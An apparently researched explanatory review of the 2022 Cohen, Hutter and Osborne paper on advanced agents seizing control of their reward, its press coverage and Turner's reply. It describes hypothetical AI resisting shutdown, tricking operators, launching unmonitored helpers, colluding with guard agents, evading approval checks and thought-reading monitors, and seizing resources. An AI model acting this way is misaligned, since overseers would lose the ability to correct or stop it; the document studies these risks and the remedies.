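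In Assumption 4, Cohen assumes that the agent can run the test without giving up much reward. He argues that anyone who denies this must believe that none of the agent's possible actions would provide such a test, which he finds hard to believe of a brilliant agent. The main reason to doubt the assumption is that someone might notice the test. Suppose, in the example above, there is a one in ten chance that people see the sheet of paper and switch the agent off for good. The agent would then need to give the near hypothesis a probability of about 26 percent, not 0.23 percent, before the test was worthwhile. A clever agent would look for a test that resembled an accident, so close supervision helps only if it also catches tests of that kind.

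Assumption 5 is about whether a takeover is possible. Felton (2022), in *Google Deepmind Scientist Warns AI Existential Catastrophe "Not Just Possible, But Likely"*, quotes the paper's example of an agent that can only print text on a screen for a human operator. The agent could trick the operator into giving it more direct ways to act. With an internet connection, it could set up any number of unmonitored helpers. In what the authors call a crude example, a helper obtains a robot, which replaces the operator and gives the agent high rewards.

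The example makes a takeover easy to imagine, but our ignorance doesn't justify a conclusion as strong as Assumption 5. People may fail to find an argument that rules out a plan only because it is hard to prove anything about a system as messy as the world. Cohen accepts one exception, the sealed room from his 2020 paper, where the agent and its operator stay together until the episode ends. He thinks one could argue from theory that the agent can't affect the outside world before then. He doubts that many developers would use such a room unless the law required it.

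Assumption 6 is the hardest to deny, partly because of how Cohen defines his terms. In his essay, Cohen defines a "dangerously advanced" AI as one that could take over the world if it wanted to, and he says Assumption 6 amounts to the claim that such an AI is a coherent idea. One can still doubt that anyone will ever build one. Cohen doesn't expect human-level AI to threaten humanity, except by helping to create something more advanced. A weaker agent would have a reason to behave well, because people would switch it off if it did anything that looked bad. In the podcast, he called it plausible, though not particularly likely, that the necessary capability was 80 years away.

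### Guards, and competition between agents

People might use other advanced agents to guard the one they are worried about. Cohen expects this to fail because the guards would want reward too. The strongest agent could offer to take over the world and give every guard the maximum reward forever, and he sees no reason for them to refuse. If two agents were evenly matched, he expects they would share control, since a single system for deflecting comets would protect both reward channels.

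One of the hosts asked about giving two agents opposite goals, so that one could succeed only by thwarting the other. Cohen compared this to two people shooting basketballs from opposite sides of the court while everyone hopes the balls will collide above the hoop every time. Eventually one player slips and the other scores. He thought the balance would be especially fragile if the agents acted by talking to people, because an agent that lost a person's trust would lose most of its influence.

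The offer to the guards is easier to refuse than Cohen suggests. A guard would have to trust a much stronger agent to keep its promise after the takeover, when nobody could enforce it. By the paper's reasoning, the stronger agent would want every available resource for its own reward channel, so it would have a motive to break the promise. The offer would also not tempt a guard that didn't aim at reward, such as one that imitated a human security officer.

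### From a secured camera to competition for energy

Once the agent controls what its camera reads, people become a threat to it, because they could take away the sheet of paper or switch off the computer. In a passage that Felton quotes, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne write that keeping control of reward over many steps "would require removing humanity's capacity to do this, perhaps forcefully". Removing that capacity would disempower people but not necessarily kill them.

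The authors expect people to die because the agent will also want the energy that people need to live. In The Conversation, they argue that the agent can always use more energy to lower the risk that something damages its camera, and they list asteroids, cosmic rays and "meddling humans" as dangers. The agent would want to use all the energy on Earth to build a fortress around the camera. People need some of that energy to grow food, so they would compete with the agent for it, and the authors expect the more capable side to win.

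In the podcast, Cohen put numbers on the usual reply to the objection that the agent would stop once its camera was safe enough. If the agent can raise its chance of getting the maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10<sup>−6</sup> to 1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>, it will. People tend to feel that using a lot of energy is wasteful, but the agent maximizes only reward. Cohen said it was unclear how anyone would build that sense of waste into the agent.

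The argument is weakest in its claim that more energy *always* helps. In Cohen's example, the extra protection lowers the risk of losing control by nine in ten million. If building it carried even a one in a million chance of breaking something important, the agent would be better off without it. Cohen relied on similar caution elsewhere in the interview. When a host asked why the agent wouldn't rewrite its own code, he said that once it was almost certain of maximum reward forever, "doing things that have never been done before" would become less attractive. Covering the last farmland with defenses would also be new.

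Cohen, Hutter and Osborne have a stronger case that the agent would disempower people than that it would use up everything people need to live. People who can reach the off switch are a large risk to its reward, whereas a few defeated farmers use only a little energy, which might or might not help the agent protect that reward. Still, a strict maximizer would take the energy if it expected even the slightest net benefit, and the authors could fairly say that nobody should want to rely on it finding none.

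The argument also depends on resources being scarce. In an interview quoted in Futurism's *We're Doomed*, Cohen said he would be "extremely uncertain" about the outcome if resources were infinite, but that competition for finite resources was unavoidable.

### What the paper added to the AIXI versions

Ring and Orseau had assumed that their agent was already confident it had a delusion box. Cohen and his co-authors explain how an agent could learn something like this. It notices that two explanations fit its experience, works out that it can test them with little loss, and runs the test. The agent only has to form hypotheses and plan well enough to satisfy the paper's assumptions. It doesn't have to be AIXI or consider every possible program.

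The paper also covers agents that never receive a reward. Its abstract describes an agent "with a learned goal planning in an unknown environment", and a reward is only one kind of evidence from which an agent might learn its goal. Any such evidence has to reach the agent by some physical route, so the agent can hypothesize either that its goal is about the world or that it is about what arrives by that route.

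Cohen said in the podcast that earlier arguments about AI risk had missed that both hypotheses are viable. This isn't quite fair to Yudkowsky, whose 2006 example of smiles and smiley faces also involved two rules that fit the same data. But nothing in that example determines which rule the system will adopt, whereas the agent in the 2022 paper can run an experiment to find out which hypothesis is correct, and it always finds that the correct one is the one its designers didn't want.

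The conclusion is worded more cautiously than the old claim that AIXI would kill its users. Announcing the paper on Twitter, Cohen wrote that he and his co-authors had reached the same conclusion as Bostrom and Russell but had noted "a few (very plausible) assumptions on which such arguments depend" (reproduced in Greek Reporter, 2022). Under those assumptions, they called catastrophe likely, not certain. Because the assumptions are listed, critics can name the one they reject, which was harder to do with the arguments on mailing lists.

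Confidence in the conclusion also depends on confidence in every assumption. If each of the six independently had a 90 percent chance of being true, all six would be true only 53 percent of the time. They probably aren't independent, since an agent good at forming hypotheses is probably also good at planning experiments and winning games. In his later essay, Cohen assigned his own probabilities and arrived at a risk of at least 39 percent.

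### Learning from people instead of rewards

The authors reviewed five approaches that might avoid the problem and had concerns about all of them. One was to give the agent a short horizon so that the test isn't worth running. With only 20 steps left, the agent could lose 7 units of reward by testing and would gain at most 3.

Another was inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent watches what people do, infers what they are trying to achieve, and pursues that goal. Russell's proposal for machines that are unsure what people want relies on this kind of learning. Researchers often describe this setup as an assistance game, in which a person and a machine work toward a goal that only the person knows.

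Cohen thinks the near hypothesis comes back in a new form when a machine records a person's actions and passes the records to the agent. The person may have acted in order to live well, but the actions also reliably put records of human behavior into the machine, and the agent might conclude that this was their purpose. It would then take over the machine to keep records of human-like actions arriving. Cohen admits that an agent might find this explanation less believable than the near hypothesis about reward. He is probably right, since this would be a strange motive for everyday actions such as making breakfast.

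He is most comfortable with imitation learning, in which a system tries only to do what a person would do in the same situation. He said in the podcast that ideally everyone would stick to it. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that a system that gained total control over humanity and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a human, because no human has ever gained such control and very few would let everyone die if they did.

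A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed with their conclusion but not with this argument. The commenter pointed out that nobody has ever been able to take control of humanity, so history contains no evidence about what people would do if they could. On this view, imitators are safe because they are weak rather than because they have good motives. This is a good objection to any plan that gives an imitator powers no person has had, such as by running a million fast copies of it. It matters less for a single system that copies human limitations as well as habits.

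Cohen, Hutter and Osborne have a practical worry about imitation. An imitator will do roughly as well as the people it copies, and many developers will want something better.

### Doing a little better than a person

Quantilization, an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, is a compromise between imitating people and maximizing reward. A quantilizer ranks the actions a person might take by how much reward they would bring, then picks one at random from the top of the ranking, such as the best 10 percent. In principle, it only takes actions that a person might take.

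But an imitator is never completely sure what a person would do, especially in a new situation. Suppose it gives a one in a million chance to a dangerous plan that a person wouldn't choose, because it can't rule the plan out. A quantilizer that picks from the best 10 percent makes any plan at most ten times as likely, so the chance rises to no more than one in 100,000. If a quantilizer instead picks from the best trillionth, and the dangerous plan brings the most reward, that plan fills the whole top trillionth and the quantilizer will choose it. Cohen concludes that a quantilizer becomes an ordinary maximizer when it selects more narrowly than its imitator's accuracy allows.

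He thinks there may be a way around this. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda designed an imitator that assigns probability only to actions it is confident a person would take, and uses the remaining probability to ask for another demonstration. A quantilizer built on this imitator would have fewer strange plans to choose from.

Training a language model with rewards while keeping it close to human text works in a similar way, and Cohen thinks it could be a path to safety if developers kept the model very close to that text. But he noticed that OpenAI had chosen whichever strength of this restriction performed best. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Russell returned to the problem with an agent that maximizes reward while staying close to a demonstrated human policy, and so avoids any action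 the human would never take.

### Watching the agent, or hiding its reward

Cohen is much less hopeful about methods that leave the agent's motive unchanged and try to catch it misbehaving. If a person has to approve every action, the agent will look for actions that seem innocent, which it would have needed anyway to gain power unnoticed. He also finds an off switch that the agent ignores in its planning inadequate, because the agent might set up a helper to protect its reward channel, and the helper would keep running after someone switched off the original.

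Cohen makes the same point about tools that read an agent's thoughts. Suppose people never give the agent a reward above 0.9. If it predicts a long run of 1s, they know it is planning to seize its reward channel. Cohen would welcome a tool that showed them this, because they could switch the agent off and keep adjusting its design until it stopped making such plans. But if they train the agent to avoid setting off this alarm, it will learn to seize the channel and give itself 0.9 instead of 1.

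His essay adds an approach that he said the paper should have included, which is to stop showing the agent its reward. The agent still tries to maximize the reward it would have received, but it never sees another one. It then can't run the test with the sheet of paper, because the near and far hypotheses no longer make different predictions about anything it could observe. Cohen acknowledged that the paper should have stated more clearly that it assumes such a test is possible.

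An agent in this position would have to act on both hypotheses at once. In the magic box example, it would put a 1 in front of the camera and protect it, but it would also put enormous effort into raising the number on the box by making the world better. Since no reward can exceed 1, neither goal would completely outweigh the other. In one of Everitt's designs, the agent follows the reward function that a harmless policy would have led to. This has a similar effect, and Cohen considers it the most likely of the existing designs of this kind to work as intended. The drawback is that the agent can learn little or nothing more about what people want.

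### Making the agent afraid of novelty

Of the proposed remedies, Cohen has worked longest on risk aversion. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), he and Hutter described an agent that considers many models of the world and judges each plan by the worst outcome that any reasonably plausible model predicts. For an unfamiliar plan, some model will predict disaster. When every option looks bad, the agent hands control to a human mentor, and it gradually learns from the mentor's actions what is safe. Cohen and Hutter hoped that the agent would do much better than some mentors, which is the reason to prefer it to one that simply imitates them. They supported this hope only with a toy example and informal arguments.

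Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, simplified the design. Their agent is a version of AIXI that really receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a terrible reward of −*L* is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. Suppose *L* is 999. If the agent thinks there is a 0.2 percent chance that its situation will lead to −999 at every step from now on, it values its future at no more than

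$$1-(999+1)\times 0.002=-1,$$

and at −1 it has to let a mentor take over.

Ebtekar and Cohen proved that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step, even though it asks for help less and less often. They also proved that if *L* is large enough, the part of the agent that maximizes reward will never be the first to cause any event with a short enough description. If "something is covering the camera" is short enough, the agent will never run the test with the sheet of paper unless a mentor does something similar first. *L* has to double for each additional bit in the description.

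No real computer can run the agent exactly, and Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will have to show whether a practical version can be both safe and useful. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad, so it may refuse to outperform its mentors if doing so would itself be new. It might also build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

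## How the press reported the paper

*AI Magazine* published the paper on August 29, 2022, and Cohen announced it on Twitter on September 6. By mid-September, news sites in several countries were reporting that scientists at Google's DeepMind expected AI to wipe out humanity. Parts of these reports were accurate, but others left out the conditions the authors had attached to their conclusion or attributed to them claims they never wrote.

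### From Twitter to the news sites

Cohen's thread had 15 posts. In the second, he wrote that the paper's key claim was in its title, and that the consequences would be "very bad" if AIs intervened in the provision of their rewards. Most of the headlines came from the third post, which began "Under the conditions we have identified" and ended "an existential catastrophe is not just possible, but likely". Later in the thread, Cohen summarized the paper's argument about competition for energy.

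Motherboard, Vice's technology site, interviewed Cohen for a story published no later than September 14, when Slashdot posted an excerpt under Motherboard's headline, *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*. The same day, Felton published an article on IFLScience that quoted the paper at length. To explain how the agent would get its reward, Felton described the number on the screen and the test in which another number covers it. Felton also reported that the authors had in mind an AI that could beat people at any game as easily as people beat a chimpanzee.

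Many later writers relied on other news reports. On September 15, MSN was carrying a story by the technology site BGR. The Indian magazine Business Today published *Google and Oxford scientists claim AI might destroy mankind in future* (Das, 2022) on September 16. On September 21, TechStory published *Research paper from Oxford and Google DeepMind says AI will replace humans* (Kandra, 2022), which repeats whole paragraphs of Motherboard's story almost word for word.

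### Headlines without the conditions

Most headline writers dropped the first six words of Cohen's third post. Felton's subheading quotes the post accurately from the seventh word on but capitalizes that word, so it looks like the start of the sentence.

The missing words make a large difference. A reader might think that the kind of agent the authors describe would have a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but that there is only a 20 percent chance anyone will ever build one. That reader agrees with the authors and puts the risk of this catastrophe at 18 percent. Someone who saw only the headlines would think the authors had put it above 50 percent.

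Motherboard's "Will Eliminate Humanity" misreported the paper, because the authors wrote "likely" and made even that depend on assumptions. In Futurism's *Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will “Likely” Annihilate Humankind*, Tangermann kept "likely" but wrote that the researchers thought it was "now" likely, as if the danger had recently grown. Tangermann quoted Cohen's third post with its opening condition and began the final paragraph with "If these assumptions hold true", but never said what the assumptions were.

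The headline of BGR's *New Paper By Google And Oxford Scientists Claims AI Will Soon Destroy* (2022) is wrong about "soon", and the article's first paragraph has "one day" instead. The University of Oxford's news item on the research, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, is about AI "that does not yet exist", and in it Cohen says there is still plenty of time before such agents become a reality. BGR also changed "likely" to "very likely", as did Das, who attributed the stronger phrase to Cohen's tweets. Cohen had called the assumptions "very plausible" and the consequences "very bad", but the catastrophe only "likely".

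The worst addition was in The Independent's headline, *‘Existential catastrophe’ caused by AI is likely unavoidable, DeepMind researcher warns*. Cohen used the word "unavoidable" about competition for energy with an agent already much more advanced than people, but he did not mean that people were bound to build such an agent. The headline also contradicts the paper's published abstract, which ends with approaches "that may avoid this problem".

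Some writers kept the conditions but misunderstood them. These were the assumptions of an argument, but BGR reported that the threat "could change based on a set of conditions", as though they were settings that made AI more or less dangerous. ForkLog's *Scientists warn that superintelligent AI threatens humanity* gave Cohen's opening words as "In these conditions", which a reader could easily take to mean the present state of the world.

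The three authors were nevertheless seriously worried about human extinction, and they had given reporters reason to sound alarmed. They considered their assumptions plausible, and in their own article for general readers in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, they wrote that using a powerful enough agent of this type would probably be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

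Motherboard also deserves credit for telling readers that the argument depended on assumptions, and for quoting the authors' admission that almost all of them were "contestable or conceivably avoidable". But its examples were only loosely related to the paper's six assumptions. One was that the program "might resemble humanity", which the argument doesn't require. The agent has to plan well and maximize reward, but it could otherwise be quite unlike a person.

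### The wrong kind of AI

The paper is about reinforcement learning, but Motherboard instead gave its readers background on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which it called "the most successful AI models today". A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. For example, one produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. Motherboard described the second network as grading the first one's performance, then moved straight on to a future AI that cheats to get its reward.

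Motherboard never wrote that the paper was about GANs, but other outlets drew that conclusion:

- Das wrote that "such networks" might one day oversee an important function and cheat.
- DNA India's *Artificial Intelligence may wipe out humans* reported that the researchers "point to" GANs.
- ForkLog reported that the researchers "based their work on" GANs.

These outlets didn't necessarily copy from one another. DNA India credits Motherboard for its interview quotations, and ForkLog cites a comment that Google gave to Motherboard, so each could have misread the original story separately. Either way, misplaced background became a false statement about how Cohen and colleagues did their research. They don't mention GANs in either version of their abstract.

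Motherboard's description of GANs was also out of date. Asked about the best-known AI models on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen explained that Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, starts from random noise and gradually removes it, and that the early GPT models predict the next word of a text. Neither sets a generator against a grader, as a GAN does.

The network that makes the images in a GAN doesn't plan a series of actions in the world to improve its later scores, but the comparison may have seemed natural because a GAN contains something like a score. Cohen called reinforcement learning an "entirely different" problem from learning to label or generate data. He allowed that learning to give correct labels resembles reinforcement learning by an agent that looks only one step ahead, but such an agent would have no reason to run the test with the sheet of paper.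 Someone who pictured an image generator trying to seize the world's energy would have been right to find the story absurd.

### Words the authors didn't write

Das also reported that the paper compared the fear of AI to the fear of alien life. The Motherboard reporter, not the paper, made that comparison, to suggest that the fear of AI followed a familiar pattern. Das extended it to wars over "energy and oil".

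The Independent made a similar mistake with a sentence about "progressing slowly – if at all – toward the goal of more powerful AI". In Motherboard's story, the sentence is outside quotation marks, in the reporter's voice. The Independent quoted it as Cohen's words and also used it as a subheading, which attributed the warning to the paper. The quotation was false but close to Cohen's view. He had told Motherboard that nobody should race to build such AI, and that it was "not a useful thing to develop" without serious work on how to control it.

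Other mistakes changed the argument itself. Tangermann wrote that machines would have an incentive to "break the rules their creators set", and Das used nearly the same words. But the agent in the paper follows its program perfectly, so stricter obedience wouldn't remove the danger.

Tangermann also wrote that the researchers argued "there's not a whole lot we can do about it", and Greek Reporter repeated this. But the researchers had reviewed several possible remedies, and in The Conversation they asked researchers to design agents that violate the argument's assumptions and policymakers to consider laws against building the dangerous kind.

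The Independent offered readers some reassurance by mentioning a 2016 DeepMind paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, about machines that don't learn to resist a "big red button". Two days after Motherboard's story, Business Today garbled this into the claim that DeepMind was "calling AI solutions 'the big red button'". The reassurance was weaker than it sounded, given Cohen's objection that an agent's helpers could keep running after someone pressed the button.

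### DeepMind and the listed affiliation

Nearly every report named DeepMind prominently. The Independent and Felton both attributed the warning to a DeepMind researcher or scientist in their headlines, but they quoted Cohen, who was a student at Oxford. BGR and Kandra referred to DeepMind "researchers", though only one of the three authors, Hutter, worked there.

After Motherboard's story appeared, DeepMind asked the site to remove the company's name. Motherboard added an update to the story and published a second article on Vice, *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*. A spokesperson said that DeepMind "was not involved in this work" and that the authors had requested corrections. The company called the affiliation printed in the journal an "error" and said that Hutter had contributed only in his position at the Australian National University. It declined to say whether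 it agreed with the paper's conclusions.

Cohen asked Motherboard for a similar correction. Motherboard kept its headline because its policy was to change one only if it contained a factual error. The disputed part, "Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper", was true. Hutter's own website described him as a senior researcher at DeepMind, and the journal listed both DeepMind and the university as his affiliations. The DeepMind affiliation was still there when Vice published its second article. The word "will" in the other half of the headline was an error, but Vice reported no complaints about it in its article.

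By DeepMind's account, the press was wrong to present the paper as the company's work, but reporters who relied on the journal's listing had made a reasonable inference. An affiliation normally shows where an author works, not whether the employer approved the conclusions. Cohen's request supports DeepMind's explanation, since he was the lead author and would have known how the work was done. But it doesn't show how the affiliation came to be printed, or whether anyone at DeepMind would have objected if the press had ignored the paper.

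Vice was suspicious and compared the episode with Google's treatment of Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team until late 2020. Gebru had co-written a paper on the ethics of large machine learning models. Vice said Google demanded that she remove her name and retract the paper, and eventually fired her. But Bloomberg's *Google Paper Cites Research at Center of Its Staff Firestorm* (2022) reports that the choice was between retracting the paper and removing the names of its Google authors, and that Google says Gebru resigned. WIRED (2021) similarly reports that a manager asked her to confirm that the paper would either be withdrawn or lose its Google affiliation. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said the paper had not met the company's standard for publication.

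The best support for the comparison comes from Gebru. After Motherboard's first story, she tweeted that she had once asked Google whether she could put her name on the paper with a different affiliation, and "was met with laughter". Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with her and whom Google also dismissed, tweeted that the company had claimed full say over what they published. If their accounts are accurate, Google denied Gebru an arrangement that DeepMind described as normal for Hutter. This is evidence of unequal treatment, but much weaker evidence that DeepMind tried to suppress the 2022 paper, since Vice reported no demand that Hutter withdraw it and no action against him.

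ForkLog's article opened by attributing the warning to scientists at "the DeepMind laboratory", though it included DeepMind's denial near the end. It also said Cohen had a doctorate, which he had not yet received, and misspelled Hutter's name as "Hatter".

### Dismissals of the headline

Many readers met the argument only in these versions, and some rejected it for reasons that didn't apply to the original. One Slashdot commenter argued that a desire for self-preservation comes from evolution, which machines don't undergo. The commenter gave the example of a cruise missile, whose developers copy its control program if it completes its mission, even though the mission destroys the missile. But the paper's agent doesn't need a survival instinct. Unlike the missile, which has nothing to protect after impact, it has a reason to survive because it expects rewards for as long as it keeps running.

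Another Slashdot reader thought the story showed the importance of giving AI the right goals, such as a rule against injuring people. On the podcast, a host made a similar suggestion, asking Cohen why people couldn't simply tell the agent to make the world better. Cohen asked where that string of text would go in the program that selects the agent's actions. He said there was no clear way to turn an instruction into a program that does what the words mean.

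A third reader, who had at least skimmed the paper, complained that it contained one equation, three lines of pseudocode and no simulations. This is a fair description of its method. BroBible's *Oxford And Google Deepmind Researchers Claim AI Will ‘Likely’ Eliminate Humanity* had reported that Cohen had completed "a study on superintelligent AI", which might suggest that such an AI already existed. The paper argues from assumptions, so a critic has to find a false assumption or a faulty step. The same reader summarized its conclusion as the obvious point that a vastly superior AI would be dangerous if people released it "without restriction or control", but one of the paper's examples is an agent that can only print text for a human operator.

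The criticism in Motherboard's article was about priorities. Khadijah Abdurahman, a researcher who studies algorithms in the child welfare system, told the site that worrying about extinction by a superintelligent AI "seems like a fear of God". She was concerned about the systems that already influence what happens to families. Her objection is a reason to focus on other problems, but it doesn't address the paper's argument. Cohen treated the two concerns as compatible. He told Motherboard that people should perhaps be more suspicious of the artificial agents they deploy today, and that they could reach this conclusion without his paper.

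Mind Matters' *Oh, Not This Again* was the clearest response to the headlines. It quoted the BGR text from MSN and another secondhand report, and objected that nobody had explained how a program doing calculations becomes "a being with wants and needs, hostilities and ambitions". It printed the paper's abstract in full but didn't discuss it. The paper didn't claim that a program would develop hostility or ambition. The agent it describes only selects actions to maximize reward, which is itself a calculation. Mind Matters could more usefully have asked whether training produces agents that aim at reward, a question Alex Turner had raised in July.

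## The objection that trained systems do not aim at reward, and Cohen's reply

The agent in the 2022 paper investigates the source of its reward to get more reward. About five weeks before the paper appeared, Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training with rewards would probably not produce an agent like that. He was criticizing a whole field rather than this paper. He said the standard textbook on reinforcement learning made the same mistake, and admitted that he had made it himself while doing a PhD on the theory of the subject.

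### What a reward does to a network

Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person trains a robot to put trash in a can by pressing a button each time it succeeds. The robot is a reward optimizer if it would choose to have the button pressed even if the floor stayed dirty, rather than have a clean floor without the button being pressed. AIXI is a reward optimizer by definition, but a trained network isn't necessarily one.

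In REINFORCE, one of the simplest training methods, the network gives each possible action a probability. After each attempt, the method changes the network's adjustable numbers, $\theta$, by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the network gave to action *a* in situation *s*, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the change to the numbers that would raise that probability fastest. *R* is the reward that followed, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Suppose a single number determines how likely the robot is to pick up a piece of trash in front of it, and the chance starts at 50 percent. With a step size of 1, one pickup that earns a reward of 1 raises the chance to 62 percent, and a second raises it to 71 percent. A pickup that earns a reward of 0 leaves the chance unchanged.

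AIXI plans ahead to collect reward, but in REINFORCE the reward only scales a change to the network after the action is over. The network may never receive the reward as an input, and the update rule doesn't require it to predict the reward. Turner therefore suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" sounds like something any agent would enjoy. He originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of such methods in general. His revised claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, which gradually shapes the network's cognition.

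Turner argues that while the robot is putting trash away, its network is probably representing the trash and the can, so training strengthens its tendency to notice trash and grab it. Later the robot may become clever enough to understand that the button triggers these changes, and could then work out that pressing the button would make it press the button more often. But it has no obvious reason to want that, because its training never rewarded it for acting in order to be updated.

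One might object that the robot could think early on, "Putting trash away leads to reward, so I'll do it," and that training would strengthen this thought. Turner asks why a robot in a blue room wouldn't just as easily think, "Putting trash away leads to the wall being blue." This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the wall stays blue whatever the robot does. The button press depends on the robot's actions, so thinking about the button could help it choose well. Turner accepts that an agent that already acts for the sake of reward would become more inclined to do so, but he doubts that most agents would start out that way.

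### Selection for reward

People who expect training to produce reward optimizers usually argue that it selects for high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their aim, so selection for high reward doesn't show that a trained system will pursue reward.

He also explains why selecting for reward can fail to determine what an agent aims at. Suppose an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in its surroundings. An agent that aims at reward, at the goal, or at red objects will get the same score, so selection can't favor one aim over another. Yudkowsky's 2006 example of smiles and smiley faces has the same structure.

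This argument is strong as long as reward and the task coincide. If the person sometimes presses the button for trash that the robot has only pushed under a rug, an agent that aims at reward will outscore one that aims at a clean floor. We can't tell from Turner's general argument how often this happens in a particular training process.

Researchers have also proved that some learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner points out that these proofs assume the agent explores everything. Such an agent would eventually travel to the other side of the world to take a drug if doing so brought an enormous reward. A real agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, so developers don't train agents this way.

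Much depends on exploration. Suppose the robot has a one in a billion chance of pressing its own button in any training episode, and training lasts 10 million episodes. It then has only about a 1 percent chance of ever pressing the button. If the chance per episode is instead one in 10,000, it will press the button about 1,000 times even before training strengthens the habit. Turner advises keeping the button away from the robot until it can understand what pressing it would do, just as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby.

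### Why the robot might refuse to press the button

Once the robot understands the button, Turner expects it to avoid pressing it. Suppose the robot cares about putting trash away and expects to deal with 100 pieces a day for 1,000 days. If it presses the button and turns into a machine that only presses buttons, it will leave nearly all of those 100,000 pieces on the floor, which is a terrible result by its present standards. This is Omohundro's argument that an agent will want to keep its present goals. Turner thinks the same reasoning explains why people who care about their dogs usually don't do things that would make them stop caring.

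Turner and Cohen disagree mainly about how an agent would regard its reward. Cohen's agent treats reward as information about what its goal is, so the test with the sheet of paper can only help it. Turner's robot already has a goal, and a reward for something else could change that goal. A commenter on Cohen's later essay gave the example of a monk who realizes that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation. The monk may still refuse to try them because he knows they would redirect his life toward narcotics. An agent like the monk would satisfy the 2022 paper's first assumption, because it is good at forming hypotheses, but it would never run the experiment.

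For this to work, the robot must come to care about trash before it understands its own training. Turner thinks this will usually be the order, but he says he holds his model weakly. He also says he hasn't tried to analyze what happens when developers start from a language model, which may have learned a lot about reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward.

People also fit Turner's view imperfectly. In a footnote, he guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is the brain's reward, a reward optimizer would make the same choice. Turner doesn't think pleasure and reward are the same, though he says he doesn't know how they are related. He calls people the strongest remaining evidence that an agent can value reward for its own sake, and he expects intelligent agents to value it this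 way to some extent, but less than their other aims.

An agent that refuses to press the button might still take it away from the person. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the post, says in another footnote that an AI would probably want to control the button so that nobody could use it to change its values. Pope calls this "convergent powerseeking, not reward seeking". A robot that cares only about trash could therefore have a reason to overpower the person at the table. If Turner is right, a trained agent might still seize the button, but not for the reason given in the reward-button argument.

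### AIXI and the limits of the objection

Turner agrees with the old argument about AIXI. He writes that AIXI "will always kill you and then wirehead forever", unless its reward is something like a constant. This claim is at least as strong as the statement Hutter denied making in 2012. But Turner considers the argument irrelevant in practice because, as far as he knows, no real system trained by reinforcement learning becomes more like AIXI as it improves.

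In September 2023 Turner added a note that the post is about model-free policy gradient methods. These methods, which include REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used relative, adjust the policy directly without learning to predict how the world will respond. The agent in the 2022 paper plans with a learned model of the world, so the post no longer applies to it directly. Turner's original conclusion was much broader, that any reasoning from the premise of reward optimization "is now suspect until otherwise supported". He had also written that he had looked at a few systems with models and thought the main lessons carried over.

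### Cohen's unfamiliar video games

Cohen replied in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. He imagines an agent that is repeatedly given a new video game and plays each one 50 times. An agent that simply liked collecting coins would do badly in any game where coins are worthless. To do well in every game, it has to use its first attempts to find out what raises the score, and then do that. Critics on Twitter answered that it could learn as people do, by starting with expectations about what counts as success and revising them. Cohen thought this described the same behavior in different words, since reward is how the game measures success.

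He then argues that an agent that had found this strategy useful in games would at least consider it elsewhere, and find that it works there too. He concludes that to be extremely good at getting reward in general, "you have to be trying to do exactly that".

On Hear This Idea, Cohen also suggested avoiding the word "reward", because people use it in different ways. He focuses on whether the agent treats some observation as evidence about its goal and can interfere with that observation. For example, a chatbot might aim only to hear its user say "perfect, that's great", and could achieve this by controlling what its microphone picks up. Cohen thinks that "it wants to win at chess" and "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same agent. He prefers the second because it draws attention to how strongly the agent must be biased toward one hypothesis about its reward.

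Turner had already accepted part of this argument. He wrote that if an agent's training covers many kinds of task, all of them might strengthen thinking about reward, while habits specific to one kind of task would be strengthened only occasionally. If there are 1,000 kinds of task, a habit of grabbing trash helps with one, but an ability to work out what earns reward helps with all 1,000. He added that such training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities.

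Cohen's example shows that a versatile agent has to learn from its score, but not that it would take control of the score. A person playing a new game also uses the score to learn what to do and tries hard to raise it. Yet most players who know how to edit the game's files don't, because that isn't what they mean by playing well. An agent trained on 1,000 games might similarly have learned to work out what success means in each game and then achieve it by playing. Such an agent would behave exactly like a reward optimizer until it could change the score some other way. If no game ever gave it that opportunity, its training gives no evidence about whether it would take it.

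Cohen might reply that an open-minded agent would test whether editing the score counts as success. In the podcast, he discussed an agent trained in a game where the star it has to reach is always on the right. When the star appears on the left, the agent should try either the star or the right-hand side, see whether it gets a reward, and adjust. Cohen expects agents that can't do this to be less capable. But an agent that never corrected its mistaken goal of going right could still be brilliant at getting there. An agent also can't make the correction unless it sees its reward while it is working, and Cohen acknowledged that some agents don't.

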